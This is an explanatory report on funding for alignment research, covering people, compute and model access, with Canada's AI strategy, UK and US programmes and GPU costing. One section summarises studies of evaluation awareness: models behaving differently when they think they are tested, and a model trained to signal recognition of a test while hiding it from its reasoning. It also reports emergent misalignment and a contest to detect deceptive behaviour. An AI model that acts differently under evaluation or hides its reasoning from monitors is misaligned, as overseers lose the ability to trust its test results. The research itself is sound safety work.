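# Funding people, compute or model access: how public and philanthropic AI money decides who can do alignment research

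## What interpretability and evaluation research need

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, but governments and foundations also fund it at universities and independent institutes. One reason is impartiality. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside reviewers lack the clear conflict of interest a developer has when it judges its own product.

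Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Evaluation research tests what a model can do and how it behaves under set conditions. The two overlap, since researchers can use interpretability tools to check evaluation results, but they need different support from funders.

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on large amounts of text. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and gives every possible next token a probability. Each layer produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every prompt even though the weights stay the same. Most interpretability work consists of reading activations, changing them, or training another tool on them.

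Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Qwen, Gemma or Olmo. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders use it through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send prompts and collect replies. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and most of these are closed. A frontier-scale model is close to the frontier in size and ability, whether or not its weights are public.

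This divide shapes what people study. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted 66 AI safety papers, published from 2020 to early 2023, by topic and by how the researchers accessed their models. Of 25 interpretability papers, 14 used a model that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine used open models, and two combined sources. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 evaluation papers did. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a model built in-house. The sample is old, and it started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it overstates industry's share of the field. That bias matters less for the pattern by topic, which follows from what the methods require.

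### People, compute and permission

Money can buy researchers' time, computing power, or permission to reach a model.

Interpretability and evaluation research needs engineers, whom universities often lack, as well as professors, doctoral students and fellows. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes graduate students who run their groups' computing clusters themselves, repairing failed machines and upgrading software libraries, while industry researchers running similar experiments leave that work to others. A grant that pays for a student may therefore pay partly for system administration.

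Compute means processors and time on them. The usual processor is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and research compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Academics combine compute from lab workstations, commercial cloud services, national supercomputers, and a campus cluster that may hold a few hundred data-centre GPUs for the whole university. National supercomputers grant each project an allocation, a share of the computer's time, usually based on a written proposal. A typical academic has dependable access to few GPUs at a time. For work on closed models, the developer owns the machines and charges researchers by the token. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that such experiments get expensive once the results have to be statistically significant.

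Researchers need no separate permission to study the internals of an open-weight model. Paying customers get some access to a closed model, but deeper access requires an agreement with the developer, who has to spend staff time on it and accept a risk of leaks. People, compute and model access are poor substitutes for one another. A researcher with a thousand GPUs still cannot look inside a closed model without the developer's agreement, and an access agreement produces no research until someone designs an experiment.

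### Three levels of access

The terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to outside scrutiny of AI systems, and Charnock and colleagues later listed in detail what each level allows.

With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts to a model and reads its outputs. A developer can also provide the model's raw reasoning text, versions saved during training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or the option to turn off safety filters. This still counts as black-box access because the researcher sees only the outputs.

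Grey-box access adds some further signals or controls. The most common signal is the probability the model gave to each token, which shows how close it came to answering differently. The most common control is fine-tuning (extra training on the researcher's own examples), which the developer can run as a service without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a higher level of access, but Charnock and colleagues include it in grey-box access, which fits the market better because customers can already fine-tune some closed models this way.

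White-box access lets a researcher inspect a model's weights and all its internal activity. The researcher can record activations at any layer, alter them while the model is writing, compute gradients (how changing each weight would affect a given output), and retrain the model towards an objective they choose. Downloading an open-weight model makes all of this possible. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which researchers run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. They separately list information from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

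There is some disagreement about how much the deeper levels of access add. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they are not enough. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones they think of, and a developer who knows the test can patch the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

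### One question at three levels

Research on whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested shows the difference in practice. "Believes" here means that something in the model's processing separates tests from ordinary use and can affect the output. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If it changes behaviour, a good score on a safety test may be a poor guide to how the model will act with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was in a test.

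The cheapest way to test whether models can tell evaluations from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five question wordings, from a pool of twenty, that drew out its best performance. The score was the chance that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The work needed API access and five people, three on the LASR Labs fellowship programme and two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

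That result shows that models can tell tests from real use when someone asks, but not whether they act on the difference. To test that, a researcher has to hold the task fixed and vary only the framing. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests in several framings. With the plain wording, the models complied 18.0 per cent of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it stated that the situation was real. Since both framings lowered compliance, they may simply have made the models more careful, and the drop under grading need not mean that the models were behaving better for the grader. Comparing outputs can establish that wording changes behaviour, but not how the model interpreted the wording.

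The method has other problems. Nayan and colleagues found 21 statistically significant framing effects out of 140 when a language model graded the replies, but only one when a keyword search did. They also varied the format of prompts independently of their purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions. One model that had seemed to detect tests fairly well (0.676 on the same scale as before) dropped to 0.508, close to guessing, because it had been recognising the layout.

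Reading a model's reasoning text is of limited help in detecting whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two successive closed models from Anthropic. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of test settings, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. A researcher who tracked only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

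Grey-box access to token probabilities can help researchers detect small differences in a model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request 10 per cent of the time under one framing and 12 per cent under another. A researcher who can only collect replies needs about 3,800 per framing for a good chance of detecting the gap. If the first token or two determine whether the model refuses, a researcher with token probabilities can detect the same gap almost at once. This access helps less with models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, because the decision is spread over thousands of tokens.

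Fine-tuning lets researchers build a model for which they already know the answer a detection method should give. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that would flag each time it recognised a test, so that they could check other detection methods against the flag. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on 164,470 invented documents (about 90 million tokens) describing a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their replies whenever they think they are being evaluated. Two further rounds of training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop mentioning tests in its reasoning.

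The training partly succeeded. With a prompt that identified it as one of the fictional models, the trained model produced the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, but on only 5.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Stating in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, and stating that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1 per cent on every dataset the researchers tested this way. The model had learned to recognise exams but mostly missed the cues that mark a safety test. On tasks that involved using software tools, it rarely produced the sign even when the prompt identified the task as an evaluation.

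Fine-tuning can show that a model is capable of tying an output to its recognition of a test, but not that a model without that fine-tuning does so. It also supplies labelled cases that questioning a model cannot. The four researchers, based in Tübingen, used one commercial model to write the documents, a second to edit the training examples and a third to grade the reasoning. They say each fine-tuned model takes a lot of work to build because every stage needs checking. A developer can offer the first stage, plain training on documents, as a service. The last stage used a modified training objective, which requires white-box access according to Charnock and colleagues' list.

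**Reading and changing internal activity.** *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* puts the case for going further in one step: if models act on a recognition they never voice, anyone who monitors outputs will miss it. The standard tool is a probe, a simple test applied to a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. At each layer they subtracted the activations for the evaluator version from those for the real-user version and averaged the differences:

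*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)]

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space. The probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along *v*, with low values meaning "test". In all six open-weight models examined, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. The models almost never mentioned a test, and the probe's value for a prompt had almost no correlation with whether the model would mention one.

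A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers add the probe's direction to the activations as the model writes, which is called steering, and see what changes. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "test", the models talked more about evaluation, by up to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. Nayan and colleagues found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed how often it complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions of the same strength had no effect. The model became safer when steered towards real use and riskier when steered towards a test, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that the size and even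 the direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

White-box evidence can mislead too. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes on their specially trained model, and two newer tools that translate activations into words. The best probe reached a median of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and the better of the newer tools reached 0.717. A probe from the earlier study on which Heidari and colleagues modelled theirs scored 0.485, about what guessing would give. In its original use it had separated two sets of prompts, but it could not identify the individual prompts on which this model recognised a test. Steering with the same direction still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent. Of all the methods, steering therefore gives the most direct evidence that an internal signal affects behaviour, and probes on their own deserve more suspicion than they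 usually get.

A university can get the machines for some of this work, but not all of it. Heidari and colleagues, three people at the Mila institute in Montreal, made 3,374 steering runs. Each used one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or two for the largest model they steered, which did not fit in the memory of one chip. They left two of their six models out of the steering experiments because they lacked the compute. They also depended on the Olmo models, whose developer is unusually open and publishes versions saved at successive stages of training. From these, they found that the internal distinction between tests and real use exists before a model learns to follow instructions and becomes sharper afterwards.

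Outsiders have so far been able to run only the first of these experiments in full on a closed frontier model. Li and colleagues call white-box methods the natural complement to their own, but add that these methods cannot be used on closed models. Developers can use them on their own models, and Anthropic has reported steering experiments of this kind.

### Which input to buy first

A talent-first strategy spends first on researchers, through chairs, fellowships, grants and salaries. In research on test awareness, it would pay for more teams like the fellows who worked with Li. A compute-first strategy spends first on processors and time on them, which would have let Heidari and colleagues steer the two models they had to leave out. An access-first strategy first secures researchers' use of closed models, by agreement, subsidy or law, which would let researchers outside Anthropic repeat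 its experiments on test awareness.

Most programmes combine these kinds of support. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which Gil and Jha's workshop was meant to inform, combined computing time with datasets, trained models, software and teaching. The mix matters because research tasks are limited by very different things. Long agent evaluations, for instance, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, are often limited by calendar time. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new test environments or repeat failed runs, and some have had only one week.

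Tools that decompose a model's internal activity are at the other extreme. The best known, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a combination of many simpler features, each of which a researcher can try to name. Training one means running the model over a lot of text, recording the activations and fitting the new network to them, often layer by layer. Nayan and colleagues used a ready-made set of autoencoders, which limited this part of their study to Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion weights. In the smaller model, most of the features that differed between test and real prompts concerned formatting.

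| Research task | People | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation: compare replies to fixed prompts | A few researchers who can design controls and check the grading | Low to moderate; API fees grow with the number of replies | Black-box; token probabilities cut the number of replies needed |
| Long agent evaluation: many steps, with software tools | Researchers and engineers, for weeks | High token bills, plus machines to host the test environments | Black-box, ideally before release, with reasoning text and with filters off |
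| Probing and steering | A small team that knows model internals | One or two H100s per run for Heidari and colleagues, over thousands of runs | White-box |
| Training tools that decompose internal activity | Interpretability specialists and engineers | High, and rising with the size of the model and the number of layers | White-box; ready-made tools exist for some small open-weight models |
| Retraining experiments | A small team with training experience, checking every stage | Moderate to high; 90 million tokens of documents in the first stage alone for Donnelly and colleagues | Grey-box for ordinary fine-tuning; white-box for custom objectives or for probing the result |

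## The case for funding people first

Every task in the table above needs someone who can design it, and advocates of funding people first argue that such people are scarcer than compute or model access. Canada has the longest national record for judging that claim. Its government began paying for AI researchers through a national strategy in 2017, then put most of its new AI money into computing power in 2024.

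### Why start with researchers

Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, quotes Elissa Strome, who leads the AI strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by public money, as saying that people "represent the greatest value in any AI ecosystem". Research on test awareness gives some idea of what she means, because one control depended on a researcher's idea and needed little extra computing. When Nayan and colleagues separated the layout of a prompt from its purpose, one model's apparent skill at detecting tests fell almost to chance.

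Advocates also point to the history of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, recounts that CIFAR began backing AI research in 1983 and kept paying university researchers through decades when most of the field thought neural networks were a dead end. Foteini Agrafioti, who headed the AI research arm of the bank RBC, recalled that using the term in a paper could end a career. CIFAR could keep these researchers working even though nobody could yet buy the computers they would need. However, neural networks succeeded only once researchers had far more computing power and data, so funding people would not have been enough by itself.

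A government that neglects training researchers for several years cannot make up the gap with a single purchase, because training is slow. Agrafioti put the time from starting graduate school to working in industry at four to five years. Nvidia, the main maker of data-centre GPUs, releases a new generation about every two years, so a cluster can fall well behind while one doctoral student is still training.

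Doctoral places are a slow response to urgent risks, since a student who starts in 2026 will finish around 2031. Funders who expect dangerous systems sooner have reason to prefer short fellowships that retrain physicists, mathematicians and software engineers. The case for funding people first assumes that human judgement will stay scarce. If AI systems come to design more of the experiments, projects will spend less of their budgets on salaries and more on the computing power those systems use.

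Good researchers can bring in machines and partners that no grant paid for. People interviewed by Canada's industry department (ISED) for its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said that companies like to settle near strong research groups. In July 2017 DeepMind picked Edmonton for its first foreign lab, and two months later Facebook announced a lab in Montreal under a McGill University professor. CIFAR did not name the first researchers under the original strategy until 2018, so the companies came for people who were already there. The Logic reported in May 2026 that DeepMind had since closed the Edmonton lab, while three professors who once led it were renewing their Canadian research chairs. ISED's interviewees also said that computing power at the research institutes helps to attract researchers.

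Governments also need advisers, preferably people who understand advanced models and do not depend on a developer for a salary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks in Montreal, publicly backed a Canadian AI safety institute in late 2023, and the government announced one the following April, according to *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024). But public money does not guarantee independence. In early 2022, the three scientists around whom Canada built its strategy all worked with foreign technology companies too: Bengio with ServiceNow, Geoffrey Hinton with Google, and Richard Sutton, for most of his time, with DeepMind.

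### Canada's research chairs

Canada adopted its AI strategy to stop losing researchers. Google had bought a start-up founded by Hinton and two of his graduate students in 2013, and Agrafioti remembered American companies hiring so many students and professors that she called it an exodus. Universities, start-ups and large Canadian companies lobbied for a response. The federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR $125 million over five years (Canadian sums are in Canadian dollars) for the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy.

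The largest item was a programme of research chairs, with a budget of $86.5 million (Galang, 2019, *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*). A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a university researcher who receives long-term money for research and for training graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. Each chair belongs to one of three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. In an evaluation of the strategy's first phase, ISED (2022) found that CIFAR passed 93 per cent of the money straight to the institutes and kept the rest for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society.

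CIFAR named 29 chairs in 2018 and another 17 in April 2019. The *Pan Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* put the number of researchers recruited or retained at 80, and by January 2022 the programme had helped universities pay for 109. Sutton said the number of core AI faculty at the University of Alberta rose from about 10 to 35 in five years. He described himself as a libertarian who dislikes government meddling, but he judged the money well spent.

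Officials and CIFAR measured success by researchers recruited and kept, students trained, papers cited and companies founded. In its 2024–25 impact report, CIFAR listed 126 active chairs and said Canada ranked fifth in the world for highly cited AI publications, fifth for new AI start-ups and sixth in a Stanford University index of national AI research and development. Government evaluators also asked whether the strategy had produced economic benefits and kept Canada competitive, but not how many chairs could run experiments on a model near the frontier.

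The evaluators described weaknesses in the evidence for these successes. In the later evaluation, 84 per cent of the chairs who answered a survey called the strategy extremely important, but the strategy paid them. The 2022 evaluators had warned of this bias. They also found double counting and implausibly high values in data that CIFAR collected from members of its research programmes, and only 30 per cent of those they surveyed responded. Provinces and companies funded the same institutes, so nobody can say how many of the researchers would have left without the federal money. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that funding chairs helps a country recruit and keep AI researchers. The evidence is weaker for alignment research, because the chairs work on everything from health care to energy.

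Louis Têtu, chief executive of the software company Coveo, complained in 2022 that too much of the return on Canada's public research went to foreign firms. Garth Gibson, who ran the Vector Institute, answered that Canadian companies had not known what to do with the discoveries, while the biggest foreign companies had. The dispute matters less to a funder of alignment research than it does for industrial policy, because a published safety method is useful wherever its author works. It matters more if a researcher joins a company and stops publishing.

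### Canada's turn to compute

When Canada renewed the strategy in 2021, it still spent far more on people than on computing. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists $208 million for CIFAR over ten years, $40 million for computing capacity over five, and most of the rest of the $443.8 million for helping businesses adopt AI. Excluding about $48 million of CIFAR's share that was for its research programmes in other fields, funding for AI researchers was roughly four times the funding for computing.

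The $40 million project was supposed to give AI researchers, particularly the chairs, priority on three new computing systems. It ran one to two years late. ISED's evaluators blamed a procurement process with many parties, a shortage of equipment, and slow agreement on how to divide the GPUs. The institutes wanted the machines quickly, but the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the national body in charge, had to show that it was sharing them fairly. In 2022 the Alliance received requests for almost five times as much GPU use as it could provide. Large language models then made the shortage worse, and stakeholders came to see the project as a stop-gap.

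In April 2024 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a $2.4 billion AI package, with $2 billion for compute and $50 million for the new safety institute. His office's two main reasons were that other countries were investing heavily in computing infrastructure and that access to it would help Canada "develop and recruit the best talent". The government thus presented compute partly as a way to protect its earlier investment in people.

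Hemmadi's report from that week cites a comparison by the think tank The Dais, which put Canada's academic and public computing capacity in November 2023 at 41 petaflops, against 82 in the United Kingdom and almost 3,726 in the United States. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) Per person, Canada's capacity was close to the United Kingdom's, but the United States had about eleven times as much as Canada.

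Academic researchers are only some of the beneficiaries of Canada's federal compute funding. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* allots up to $700 million to projects that build commercial data centres. Up to $1 billion goes to public infrastructure, including a supercomputer for researchers and industry, a secure facility for government and industry, and up to $200 million for expanding existing systems. The remaining $300 million is for a Compute Access Fund, which subsidises purchases of computing time. Trudeau's office had promised that the fund would support "researchers and industry", but the later programme description refers to "innovators and businesses". An academic who studies the internals of language models must therefore rely mainly on the public machines. ISED's evaluators noted that the new federal money had "yet to hit the ground" and that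 a lack of GPUs was still limiting research.

Meanwhile, the money for people nearly ran out. CIFAR and the three institutes warned the government that they would lose their means of recruiting after 31 March 2026, according to an article republished by FIPA, a privacy and information-rights group in British Columbia. In May 2026 the government and CIFAR announced $24 million for 22 new and 20 renewed chairs, which brought the total to 143. Existing positions had funding until at least March 2027.

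In June, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) promised to raise the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, describes this as roughly 70 more appointments, but CIFAR counted 143 chairs in May, which makes the increase under 60. CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, welcomed the plan in *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (CIFAR, 2026) as proof that research and talent remain the "primary engine" of Canada's technological future.

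The larger sums in the June strategy were for computing. The government added $700 million to the Compute Access Fund, for small and medium-sized businesses, and committed to a public supercomputer by 2031 that researchers and these businesses will share. Its reasoning had shifted towards sovereignty, because Canadians were training models on foreign cloud services, under laws that Canada does not control. *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026) reported in November that the enlarged fund, now worth $1 billion, would open with a call for projects in health and life sciences. The November budget also promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts of computing capacity. All the AI data centres now available in Canada total about 300 megawatts, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*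 (Nichols, 2026).

| Date | Researchers and institutes | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $125 million over five years, including $86.5 million for chairs | No separate sum |
| 2021 | About $160 million over ten years for CIFAR's AI programmes | $40 million over five years |
| April 2024 | $50 million to set up a safety institute | $2 billion over five years |
| May–November 2026 | $24 million for 42 chairs; nearly 200 chairs planned; $50 million more for the safety institute | $700 million more for businesses' computing; a public supercomputer by 2031; 500 megawatts for Canadian AI companies |

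These figures exaggerate the change in priorities, because computers cost much more than professors. The May announcement comes to about $570,000 a chair. At that price, 70 more chairs would cost about $40 million, a small fraction of the increase in the compute fund. Canada kept recruiting researchers, but it found that those it had already recruited did not have enough computers. It then gave much of the new computing money to companies.

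### How money reaches alignment researchers

Few chairs are specifically for alignment, and much of the field's money for people comes through shorter, more targeted schemes. The best known is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which began in Berkeley, California, in late 2021. It pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, and some fellows then stay on for longer projects. Mentors pick their own fellows, often after setting a research task, so selection depends heavily on what current researchers find promising. For summer 2026, MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and offered each fellow a stipend of US$15,000 plus US$12,000 for compute. At US$3 an hour for an H100, the compute allowance buys 4,000 GPU-hours, or more than five months on one chip. That is enough for many of the probing and steering experiments described earlier,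 but not for training a large model.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives larger and more varied grants. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about US$40 million over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word statement, so people outside the field could apply with little effort. The money could cover anything from credits for a company's API to starting a new research organisation, so applicants could ask for whichever resource they lacked.

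Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced US$10 million for 27 AI safety projects that same month, or about US$370,000 each. The grants came with computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and access to OpenAI's models. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes another programme, a contest for researchers at universities and non-profits. Red teams set the challenge, and blue teams must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour that they do not know about in advance. This is a sensible use of a funder's influence, because a probe can look impressive when its inventors choose the test. Donnelly and colleagues found this when they tried an established probe on their own model.

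State grants have also come to combine cash with compute. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute. Researchers could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for experiments that would usually be beyond a university's reach. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries.

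Funders have practical reasons to put compute and people in the same grant. A researcher who wins money and then has to compete separately for compute may lose months of a short fellowship. Cloud credits avoid the procurement delays that Canada met. They also cost a cloud company less than their list price, so a public funder can attract contributions that it would not get in cash. But credits tie researchers to the donor's service, and when the donor also develops AI models, part of the money for independent research comes from the companies under study. Some AI companies also run their own fellowships, where this problem is worse.

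A government can also hire researchers directly. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gives them substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical people into government at below private-sector salaries. This suggests that interesting work, computing resources and model access can partly make up for lower pay. However, the institute has no legal right to the models, and in autumn 2026 it lost early access for 17 days. Canada has announced a smaller scheme, a fellowship to bring technical specialists into government to evaluate and buy AI systems.

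Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute should avoid becoming a research funder because it risks overstretching its technical staff, who are its most critical asset. The worry is reasonable, since the people who test models would also have to review proposals, and doing that well takes time. But those people also know which questions matter most for the newest systems, and few other public bodies have staff who do. A funder without such staff would have to borrow reviewers, probably from the AI companies or from the small circle of researchers who are themselves applying for money.

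### Small budgets and small questions

The main objection to funding people first is that researchers without compute or model access choose smaller questions. A doctoral student who can use one GPU will plan a project that fits on it, so the larger experiment never appears even among rejected applications. Training a researcher for five years and then restricting her to toy models wastes much of the training's value. Canada's experience supports the objection, since its government spent years recruiting researchers before it admitted that they needed far more computing power.

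Advocates reply that much useful alignment work costs little. The field is young, many basic questions about model behaviour remain open, and a well-chosen experiment on a small model can change what other researchers study.

The best recent example is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), a team from a small non-profit, several universities and the UK institute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a security class. The effect disappeared, so it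 depended on the apparent purpose of the code and not on the flaws alone.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers did the heavy computing, so the team needed neither a cluster nor the model's weights. The team contributed the idea, the data and the controls. This is strong evidence for the talent-first view, though the work depended on grey-box access to a closed model.

A follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, whereas the original study had used an open model with 32 billion. The models were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and a very small set of added weights was enough to cause the change. Turner and Soligo did this work through MATS, with mentors from Google DeepMind. Other researchers can now study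 the effect on a single ordinary GPU, so a short fellowship lowered the cost of a whole line of research.

Inexpensive research had discovered emergent misalignment and explained it in small models, but outsiders could not look for its cause inside GPT-4o, where it was first found, because OpenAI has not released the weights. OpenAI's own researchers did that work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o's activations and found features linked to a "misaligned persona", which they could strengthen or weaken to change the model's behaviour.

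A list of successes is also biased, because it includes the questions that people with little money managed to answer and leaves out those they never tried. It can show that cheap work is valuable, but not that expensive work would have added little.

The study by Heidari and colleagues at Mila is unusual in recording what the team had to leave out for lack of compute. Canada's national programme had already funded the team's senior member, Guillaume Rabusseau, who has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, but the team lacked the compute to steer two of the models. Neither would have needed a supercomputer. The largest model in the study has 49 billion weights, which take up about 98 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and fit in the memory of two H100s. Many universities already own this kind of machine, and a compute allowance attached to the research grant could have supplied the time the team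 needed on one.

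## The case for funding compute first

Advocates of funding compute first are thinking of experiments on models much larger than the two that Heidari and colleagues left out, and of research groups that own no large machine. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence to a British government inquiry, recommended more computing capacity for academics, especially those working on AI safety and security. It argued that whoever has large-scale compute will determine which interests shape the development of AI.

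Two national programmes now take this approach. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a pilot in January 2024 and pools machines that agencies, universities and companies already run. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 with two government-funded supercomputers.

### Why share a large machine

Running a large model requires a minimum amount of hardware. The largest version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least eleven H100s to hold the model, and in practice sixteen, because the chips usually come in servers of eight. Retraining takes far more memory. The standard method stores about 16 bytes per weight for the weight itself, its gradient and a running record of earlier gradients. For this model, that comes to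 about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 H100s, before counting the activations.

Tools that decompose a model's internal activity also need a lot of storage. At each layer, the same Llama model represents every token as 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes. A single layer's activations over a billion tokens would fill about 33 terabytes, and the model has 126 layers. Researchers can avoid this storage by using the activations as the model produces them, but then they have to run the model again for each new tool they train.

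GPU-hours are therefore not interchangeable. One GPU running for 81 hours and 81 GPUs running for one hour both use 81 GPU-hours, but only the 81 GPUs together have enough memory to retrain this model by the standard method. Researchers need less memory if they store the weights less precisely or train only a small set of added weights, as Turner and colleagues did with smaller models. But storing weights less precisely slightly changes the activations that interpretability researchers want to measure, and training only added weights rules out experiments on how ordinary training changes the whole model.

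Few research groups need a machine of this size all year. A laboratory that needs 80 GPUs for ten days, twice a year, would use 38,400 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of what 80 GPUs can supply in a year. If no one else used the machine, it would stand idle for the rest of the year. A dozen such laboratories could share it and still leave time for repairs.

Sharing also affects whether a government saves money by buying a supercomputer instead of renting one, because the saving depends on researchers keeping the machine busy. Isambard-AI, the larger of the two British supercomputers, is a £225 million facility, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about 94 pence an hour for each of its 5,448 chips. Renting an H100, a comparable chip, costs about US$3 an hour, or a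 little over £2. If the machine were busy only half the time, each useful hour would cost almost £1.90 per chip, and electricity and staff costs could cancel out the remaining saving.

Public machines also free researchers from some of the conditions that companies set. Someone who studies a closed model through an API works under the developer's terms, and the developer can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on a public machine can keep the same weights for years and record any of its activations.

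Students learn to run large experiments on these machines while professional staff maintain the hardware. Gil and Jha describe graduate students who spend their time repairing their groups' clusters, and this arrangement would relieve them of that work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported 6,000 students, though this includes people who used it for a course as well as those doing research.

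### How an allocation works

A researcher starts with a short proposal. For its first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot asked for up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing and storage required, the help the team would want from the computing centres' staff, and the team's experience. The applicant has to turn the planned experiment into a number:

GPU-hours = runs × GPUs per run × hours per run

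A study with 3,000 steering runs, each taking half an hour on two GPUs, needs 3,000 GPU-hours, plus a margin for failed runs. Reviewers for the first call considered whether the plan was feasible, whether it needed a large machine and whether the team knew how to use one.

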